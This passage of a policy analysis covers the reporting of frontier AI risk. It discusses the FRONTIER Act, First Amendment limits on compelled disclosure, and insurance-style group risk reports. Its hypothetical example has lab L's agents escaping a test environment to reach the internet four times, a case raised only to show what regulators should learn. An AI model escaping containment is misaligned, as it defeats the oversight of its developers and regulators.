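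Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors.

That change to the override matters more for group-wide reporting than any other in the bill. If federal law set a ceiling and left out parent companies, New York's AI office could not require its developers to report on their corporate groups. If federal law set a minimum, states could try requiring such reports and Congress could copy whatever worked. Developers would prefer the ceiling because one set of rules costs less to follow than four, and reasonable people might agree if the federal rules were strong.

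A law in 2027 is possible but far from certain. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counted 11 bipartisan co-sponsors for the FRONTIER Act and identified opportunities for legislation in several areas, but described the scope and timing of any law as uncertain because of divided government. On 4 December, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on the core ideas and no agreement on whether to override state law.

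President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto. Even an ordinary bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, four more than Democrats have.

### When can the government make a company speak?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. It applies equally to Congress and the states, so a federal law would face the same limits as a state law.

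The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer in Ohio had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to mention those costs in his advertisements. Under the test, the government may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome. Several appeals courts have since accepted aims other than preventing deception.

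*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) narrowed that test. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to display a notice about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. The Court held 5–4 that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own and abortion was a controversial subject. Outside *Zauderer*, a law that compels speech is normally valid only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws meet that standard. An intermediate test applies to much commercial speech, and the clinics' notice failed that one too. The Court added that it was not questioning health and safety warnings long considered permissible.

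Much of an AI risk report should pass the lenient test. The number of times L's agents escaped a test last year is a fact about L, and so is the name of the firm that hosts its training. A sentence such as "there is a one in five chance of a serious accident within a year" is much harder to defend, because it is a prediction that experts disagree about.

In 2023 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, blocked a state requirement to warn that the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer. The court considered the warning controversial because most regulators had not reached that conclusion. Developers could make the same argument against a compulsory warning that their models might cause a catastrophe.

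In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California requirement that large social media companies report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought this forced companies to express views on contested political questions, and it applied the strict test. A developer would cite this case against a duty to state what level of catastrophic risk it finds acceptable. The state would answer that a company's tests of its own product are closer to a car maker's crash data than to a view on hate speech. The outcome would depend on whether the court saw the report as product safety information or as political opinion.

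SB 53 mostly requires large developers to describe their own procedures and assessments, which makes it easier to defend than a law requiring them to publish a probability or a prescribed warning. The FRONTIER Act goes further by making very large developers publish an outside verifier's judgement of them. Listed companies already publish their auditors' opinions, which helps the government's case, but AI verifiers don't yet have agreed standards as accountants do.

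Developers have begun to test AI transparency laws in court. In December 2025 xAI sued over AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, arguing that it compelled speech and exposed trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law at that early stage. The federal government may bring cases too. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to identify those that might unconstitutionally compel AI companies to disclose information.

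### California's climate disclosure laws

Two California climate laws raise the same question for thousands of companies. SB 253 covers American companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in yearly revenue, and requires them to publish their greenhouse gas emissions every year. SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change.

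Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce sued, and in November 2025 the Ninth Circuit suspended SB 261, but not SB 253, while it considered their appeal. The court did not explain in its short order why it treated the two laws differently. The most likely reason is that the emissions figures required by SB 253 come from measurement, while the risk reports required by SB 261 contain a company's judgement about an uncertain future. The court heard arguments on 9 January 2026 and had not ruled by April, when Mondaq described the case. By then, about 120 companies had voluntarily filed SB 261 reports.

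If the courts struck down SB 261 because it compels opinions about risk, a requirement to publish AI risk reports would be at serious risk too, at least in the western states. A decision upholding SB 261 would help AI regulators less than they might hope. Investors have asked for climate risk reports for years, and many companies already followed a common format, so a court could treat those reports as ordinary commercial information without addressing reports about rogue AI models.

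The climate laws also treat corporate groups differently from SB 53. Both let a parent file one report for itself and its subsidiaries. California's Air Resources Board, which administers them, generally measures each company's revenue separately. But if a parent and its subsidiaries file their state taxes as a single business, the subsidiaries' revenue counts towards the parent's, according to Mondaq. In the earlier example, that rule would require P, with $4.12 billion in revenue, to report but not L, with $120 million, which is the reverse of their positions under SB 53.

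An AI law could adopt this approach and put the duty on the company at the top. Basing revenue on tax filings would also settle much of the argument over how to add up a group's sales. Some of the board's other choices would suit AI badly. It excludes tax-exempt nonprofits, which in an AI law could excuse the foundation above OpenAI. It also uses the lower of the past two years' revenue. If L earned $450 million in 2027 and at least $900 million in each later year, a $500 million threshold would not cover L until 2030, a year later than under SB 53.

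### Would confidential reports be safer in court?

A confidential report is probably easier to defend than a public one. Regulators have long needed information from the companies they supervise, and banks and insurers give them forecasts and opinions every year. Confidential reporting also doesn't require a company to criticise its product in front of its customers. The government can also argue that it chose the less intrusive method, which matters under the stricter tests.

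A disclosure requirement can still violate the First Amendment even if the disclosures are kept confidential. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's demand that charities confidentially disclose their main donors, partly because the state rarely used the lists. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a law that made online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material and give the assessment to the attorney general on request. The state pointed out that the assessments would stay confidential, but the court said the First Amendment could still apply to a duty to write them, and kept that part of the law on hold.

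The court in *NetChoice* was troubled most by the state's use of companies to discourage lawful speech. A report on whether agents can escape a test or whether thieves could copy model weights does not raise that problem, but a report on whether a chatbot's answers are too dangerous comes closer to it. A disclosure law would be more likely to survive in court if lawmakers asked about specific hazards and showed that officials use the information, which California could not show for its donor lists.

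Secrecy would prevent outsiders from checking a developer's claims and voters from knowing whether the regulator had ignored a warning. It also would not guarantee candour, as the empty answers on Form F showed.

Congress could require companies to publish facts such as incident counts, ownership and the names of their outside testers, and to give their risk estimates only to the regulator. The regulator could then publish its own assessment of the industry and would have to defend its conclusions in public. This would not be compelled speech, because no company would have to endorse the assessment.

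## What should a group-wide annual risk report contain, and who should sign it?

A group-wide annual report should cover what the developer's reports leave out, such as the parent company's decisions on safety spending and the conditions that investors and hosts attach to their support. The chief executive of the company at the top of the group should sign it after asking the people who would know. Partners should sign only for facts about their own business. No law requires such a report for AI, but insurance regulators have years of experience with a similar one, and two proposals from 2026 suggest what to ask and how to check the answers.

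### Four ways to assign the duty

If only the developer reports, the regulator hears about models, tests and incidents from the people who know them best, and one company is responsible for the whole report. But a developer may hesitate to criticise whoever funds it. Suppose, as before, that laboratory L asked its parent P for $3 million to isolate a test environment, and P refused. L could mention the refusal in its report, but the explanation would have to come from P.

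If the parent company reports for the whole group, it has to give its reasons. This would add a lot at Google DeepMind and xAI but almost nothing at Anthropic, which has no corporate parent. The parent's lawyers might also tone down the AI developer's warnings, so the law should make the parent attach the developer's section unedited.

If partners file their own reports, the regulator can check L's account against a second source. A Commerce Department proposal would have required owners of large computing clusters to file such reports (Federal Register, 2024). After an accident, however, L might argue that the filing from its host, cloud firm C, proves C knew of the danger. That argument is weaker if C reports only on its own machines, contracts and decisions.

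Finally, the law could make the developer obtain information from its partners by contract, as European banks must. A state could do this without any power over C, but L depends on C's machines and may not dare to insist on answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of the leading developers, in which auditors would draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company withholds access without good reason. If that rule applied when C refused to answer, it would punish L for something it can't control, so C would need to face its own penalty for refusing.

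| Who reports | What the regulator gains | Who is responsible | Cost | How firms could avoid the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | Models, tests and incidents | The developer, for everything | Lowest | Take sensitive decisions at the parent |
| The head of the group, for all its companies | Also budgets, priorities and use of the models by sister companies | One company with power over the rest | Moderate | Give up formal control but keep influence by contract |
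| The developer and each partner, separately | Also computing totals, intrusions and contract terms, from a second source | Each firm, for its own statements | Highest, because more firms need lawyers | Spread the work over many small hosts |
| The developer, using facts that partners must give it by contract | Much the same facts, but the developer handles them first | The developer | Moderate | Agree weak terms or don't press for answers |

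Combining the designs would cover more of the industry than using any one alone. P would sign one report that includes L's section, and C would send a page about itself directly to the regulator. A developer with no parent would sign as the head of its own group.

### Who belongs in the group?

C owns 27 percent of L, so under the insurance regulators' 10 percent test, C belongs to the group unless it can show otherwise. Under a majority test, only P, with 73 percent, controls L. C is then an outside partner, and a duty that applies only to the group does not cover it.

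The 10 percent test covers more firms, but both P and C would qualify as controllers, so the law would have to specify which of them files. If the same test also decided whose revenue counts, C's revenue would count towards L's size.

Lawmakers could avoid both problems by using two tests. The company with most of the votes, or the power to appoint most directors, would file the group's report. Any other company with at least 10 percent of the shares would file only a partner's page. If non-voting shares counted, the second test would cover Amazon and Google, which the insurance test misses. Another trigger, such as supplying a fifth of the developer's computing, would cover hosts that own no shares.

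Firms would adapt to these thresholds. An investor could keep its stake at 9.9 percent, and a developer could split its computing among six hosts that each supply about 17 percent. The regulator would therefore need the power to add a partner by name.

### What makes a risk reportable?

The wording of Form F, the insurers' report, let companies leave out any risk they thought they had under control. In the NAIC survey, some state regulators proposed that the form cover risks that may do harm "if not effectively mitigated or remediated". One suggestion was to make groups state whether they have no serious risk or have one that they control, and in the second case describe the control.

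An AI report could cover any activity, decision or dependency that might contribute to a catastrophic risk if the safeguards failed. Suppose L's agents reached the internet from a test environment four times last year. L could omit the escapes under Form F's wording once it believed it had fixed the fault, but under the broader wording it would report them, along with the repair and the evidence that the repair worked.

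Broader wording also encourages boilerplate, because almost anything might contribute to a disaster. Partnership on AI's draft *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (July 2026) advises companies to leave out immaterial information, even where a reporting standard calls for it, because long reports can hide what matters. This is sensible, but the draft relies on existing definitions of materiality, and the one based on investors' needs can miss grave risks to the public.

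A few fixed reporting triggers would limit both padding and omission. For example, P might have to report every refused safety request above $1 million, every unreleased frontier model in use within the group, and every contract that makes it costly to delay a release. If P had nothing to report under a heading, it could explain what it examined before answering "none", as the survey also suggests.

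### Which topics should it cover?

Partnership on AI's draft groups its questions under governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets, headings that investors know from sustainability reports. The draft creates no new duties and is for any company that develops or uses AI, such as a laboratory or a hospital chain.

The questions about the *value chain*, meaning a company's suppliers, customers and other business partners, are the most useful for a corporate group. Partnership on AI wants companies to consider where AI risks are concentrated, how contracts divide liability, which risks only another firm can reduce, and what leverage they have over that firm. It also suggests that companies disclose the people, money and time they devote to AI risk, and how AI results affect executives' performance reviews. P's answers would fill many of the gaps in L's reports. But P would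 be describing C from the outside, and the draft doesn't require C to confirm the description.

Brundage and colleagues explain why questions about individual models are not enough. They call it an *abstraction error* to judge a whole company by one part of it, and describe four common kinds:

- the main product is safe, but the company runs a riskier version elsewhere;
- someone changes the settings after the test, perhaps by giving the model a new tool;
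- each component is safe alone, but the combination isn't;
- the public service is well defended, but the servers that store the model's weights are exposed.

In the example, those servers belong to C, so an audit limited to L's own systems could miss the weakest point. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine models, computing hardware and governance together. Governance includes the incentives of the staff who write the company's safety documents. At L, those incentives depend partly on P.

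### A model report

Suppose P files its report in March. The main entries might read as follows.

| Topic | L's entry | P's entry | C's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and computing | Our largest training run used 3 × 10^26 operations. We use the resulting model only in-house. | Our software division has used this model since October. | L used about 3.9 × 10^26 operations on our machines last year. |
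| Tests and incidents | Agents reached the internet from a test environment four times. | L told us about two of the four. | We saw unusual outgoing traffic on one of the dates and told L the next day. |
| Safety spending | We asked for $3 million to isolate the environment and for 12 more testers. | We refused the $3 million and paid for 8 testers. We gave priority to sales staff. | None. We checked our contracts, and we do not fund L's safety work. |
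| Deadlines | We plan to release the model in June. | L's executives lose a fifth of their bonus if the release is late. | L must offer new models on our cloud first. |
| Security of model weights | 41 people can copy the weights. | None of our staff can copy them. | Intruders entered our office network once but did not reach L's machines. |
| Power to stop | We can halt training within an hour but must still pay C. | Our board has not decided who may order a halt. | We can shut down L's cluster in ten minutes. |

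The entries are useful mainly because the regulator can compare them. C's total exceeds L's largest run by 0.9 × 10^26 operations, and L would have to explain the difference, perhaps by citing experiments and customer use. If both figures are right, the regulator can rule out a second run on C's machines alone that exceeded California's threshold of 10^26 operations.

P's entries raise harder questions because its software division uses an unreleased model from L, whose test environment has leaked four times, and P knew about only two of the leaks. L's executives also have a financial reason to keep to the June date. Under the state laws, L would have to cover the internal use of its model in its summaries, but nobody would have to report P's refusal, the bonus or the contract with C.

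### What to publish and what to withhold

| Topic | Published | Given only to the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Models and computing | The number of frontier models in use, including in-house ones | Computing totals and the unreleased model's capabilities |
| Tests and incidents | The number of escapes and any harm to outsiders | How the agents got out |
| Safety spending | The amounts L requested and P granted | P's reasons |
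| Deadlines | The existence of the bonus and the contract term | Dates and sums |
| Security of model weights | Who last tested the defences, and when | Access numbers and details of the intrusion |
| Power to stop | Who may order a halt | The technical means and the time needed |

The published column contains only facts, and a requirement to publish facts is easier to defend in court than a requirement to publish opinions about risk. P may still dislike disclosing that it refused a safety request, but disclosure would let outsiders ask why before an accident happens.

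A single public document would not suit every reader. According to Partnership on AI, incident reports mainly serve regulators, business customers, insurers and safety researchers, while investors make little use of them. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full audit report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and publishing a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. If an auditor did the same for a summary of the group report, readers would know that P had not published only the flattering parts.

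A file listing the weaknesses of three companies could help spies. To reduce that risk, C could send its security details directly to the regulator, so that neither P nor L would hold them. Officials could read the most sensitive parts of L's section at L's offices. Brundage and colleagues recommend similar arrangements for auditors, borrowing "clean rooms" and "clean teams" from company mergers, where a few people see secret information but stay out of related business decisions. Keeping the information in separate places would slow the regulator's work, but a thief would have to break into several of them to get everything.

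### Who signs, and what do they promise?

Under the NAIC's model rules for Form F, a company has to make a formal statement about the filing's accuracy only when it reports no risks. NAIC staff found that many filings therefore lacked one. When some states asked for a signed assurance with every filing, companies generally agreed, so providing one does not seem to have been a great burden.

The Arizona Department of Insurance and Financial Institutions' *Instructions for the Completion of the Enterprise Risk Report* (2020) require an officer to certify that they are familiar with the report's contents and that the facts are true "to the best of his/her knowledge, information and belief". A second officer also signs. An executive who never asked any questions could still sign honestly. P's chief executive, for example, could do so without knowing about the two escapes that L had not mentioned.

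A duty of reasonable inquiry would close that gap. American securities law has imposed a similar duty since 2002. A listed company's chief executive and finance chief must certify that they have set up controls so that people in its subsidiaries report material information to them. For the AI report, P's chief executive could certify that she had questioned L's head of safety, P's finance and security chiefs, and any sister company using L's models, and had read their answers.

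L's head of safety would sign L's section and could attach a statement of any disagreement with P. C would choose an officer to sign its page. A named person would then be responsible for each statement, which addresses much of the concern about diffused blame. P could not excuse a false statement about L by claiming that C should have checked it.

Partnership on AI suggests that companies disclose whether the board signs off on AI risk assessments. A board's approval is useful, but if twelve directors approve a report together, it can be hard to hold any one of them to account. Brundage and colleagues cite financial auditing research in which results improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings. However, requiring personal signatures may lead P's lawyers to cut the report down for fear of lawsuits.

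### How much outside checking?

Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* to indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. At higher levels, auditors have more access and accept fewer claims without checking them.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months, mostly using one system from the outside | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and undisclosed systems | $300,000 to $600,000 |
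| 2: moderate | Months, with several systems, internal records and staff interviews | Careless practice and cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas they did not sample, and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years, with access to all models, staff and decisions | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
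| 4: very high | Continuous, with surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, some recent assessments had reached level 1. Level 3 looked very difficult and level 4 infeasible, though they thought both might become possible during 2027 with enough investment. They call their cost estimates highly uncertain. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that assess AI models and would probably benefit if audits became compulsory.

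A level 1 audit would do little to verify the group report, because the auditor looks at one system and largely accepts what the company says. At level 2, the auditor could find L's request for $3 million in the decision records and compare L's computing records with C's total. To check P's reasons for refusing, the auditor would need the same access at P, since the relevant emails may exist only there.

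The auditor should also be independent of the whole group. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees. Brundage and colleagues think frontier AI might need a higher limit because there are so few clients. Fees from L and P should be counted together under any limit, because otherwise P could reward a lenient audit of L with work elsewhere in the group.

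### Updates during the year

An annual report can go out of date within weeks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check things more often the faster they change. Auditors would check governance once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor the settings of live products. A favourable finding would lapse when one of its assumptions stopped being true.

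Budgets, contracts and lines of authority change slowly enough that a yearly report can cover them. P could file an update within 30 days if it sold control of L, cut the safety budget sharply or gave another subsidiary an unreleased model. C could do the same if it withdrew computing capacity. Incident notices would keep their much shorter deadlines.

The 2024 Commerce proposal would have required a company that no longer met the reporting conditions to file seven more quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed. With a similar rule, a group could not avoid reporting for long by briefly dropping below a threshold.

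### Duplication and cost

P could attach the reports that L already writes and add only what they leave out. But insurance regulators have learned to be careful with this shortcut, because many large groups simply referred them to public documents.

The American Academy of Actuaries' *Practical Considerations in Completing and Using Form F Effectively and Efficiently* (2018) uses three hypothetical companies to show when a second report is worthwhile. A small insurer is exempt from the larger risk assessment, the ORSA, so Form F is the regulator's only view of its material risks. A domestic group whose ORSA covers the whole group up to its top company might not need Form F. An international group whose ORSA covers only part of the business does need it, because Form F may be the regulator's only view of the rest. By the same reasoning, Meta could combine its reports because it is both the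 developer and the top company. Alphabet and SpaceX, as parent companies, would each have something to add to the developer's report.

Texas partly addresses NAMIC's complaint about the burden on small groups by letting even insurers with $300 million to $500 million in premiums request an exemption if they explain the hardship, according to FindLaw. A similar exemption for AI developers would be risky, because a laboratory with little revenue can train a dangerous model. It would be better to let small laboratories file a shorter form.

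Reliable cost figures for Form F are hard to find, so the audit prices above are the nearest guide. The next table adds a rough estimate for writing the report, assuming that staff cost $200 an hour and outside lawyers $1,000. The hours are guesses: 2,000 for L's staff, 800 for P's and 400 for C's. Under the contract design, L's staff spend 2,200 hours and C's spend 200.

| Design | Staff hours | Lawyers' hours | Cost |
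|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | 2,000 | 200 | $600,000 |
| Head of the group for all | 2,800 | 250 | $810,000 |
| Developer and partner separately | 2,400 | 400 | $880,000 |
| Developer, with facts obtained by contract | 2,400 | 300 | $780,000 |
| Combination in the model report | 3,200 | 450 | $1.09 million |

With a level 2 audit at $1 million, the combination would cost about $2.1 million a year, or about $3.2 million if all the hours were twice as high. Even the higher figure is less than 1 percent of the roughly $417 million that L's training run cost on the earlier assumptions. The cost would be harder to bear for a laboratory with L's $120 million in revenue and no parent, since $2.1 million is 1.75 percent of that revenue. But that laboratory would spend less because it would have no parent's section to write, and L already does some of the work for the state laws, so not all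 of the cost would be new.

### Mistakes, lies and unread reports

California's maximum penalty of $1 million is about 0.02 percent of L's and P's combined revenue, and the ban on misleading statements does not apply to P or C. Under the 2024 Commerce proposal, the penalties for failing to comply included a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting*. The fine would be negligible for a large company, but an executive would take the prison term seriously. An officer of a listed company who wilfully certifies a false financial report can face a fine of up to $5 million and up to 20 years in prison.

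Penalties that severe could also make executives sign only the vaguest statements. Under a better scale, P would pay nothing for an honest mistake it corrected promptly, but would pay a fine based on the group's revenue if it had failed to make reasonable inquiries. Personal penalties would apply only to someone who knew a statement was false. An estimate that later proved wrong would not count as false if the signatory had believed it. The same rules should apply to C's page and to an answer of "none".

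The regulator also needs staff who can challenge a poor answer. In the NAIC survey, regulators who pressed insurers for more detail reported "varying levels of success". The Commerce proposal would have given companies 14 days to correct an incomplete report and seven days to answer a question, which would at least have prevented long delays.

Few companies would have to file, so the workload should be manageable. If eight groups reported and two specialists each spent six weeks on every report, including a meeting with the signatories, the work would take 96 person-weeks a year, or about two full-time posts. The state could charge the groups for this, as insurance regulators do for examinations. Finding people who understand frontier models and will work for a government salary would be harder, so lawmakers should fund and fill those posts before the first reports are due.
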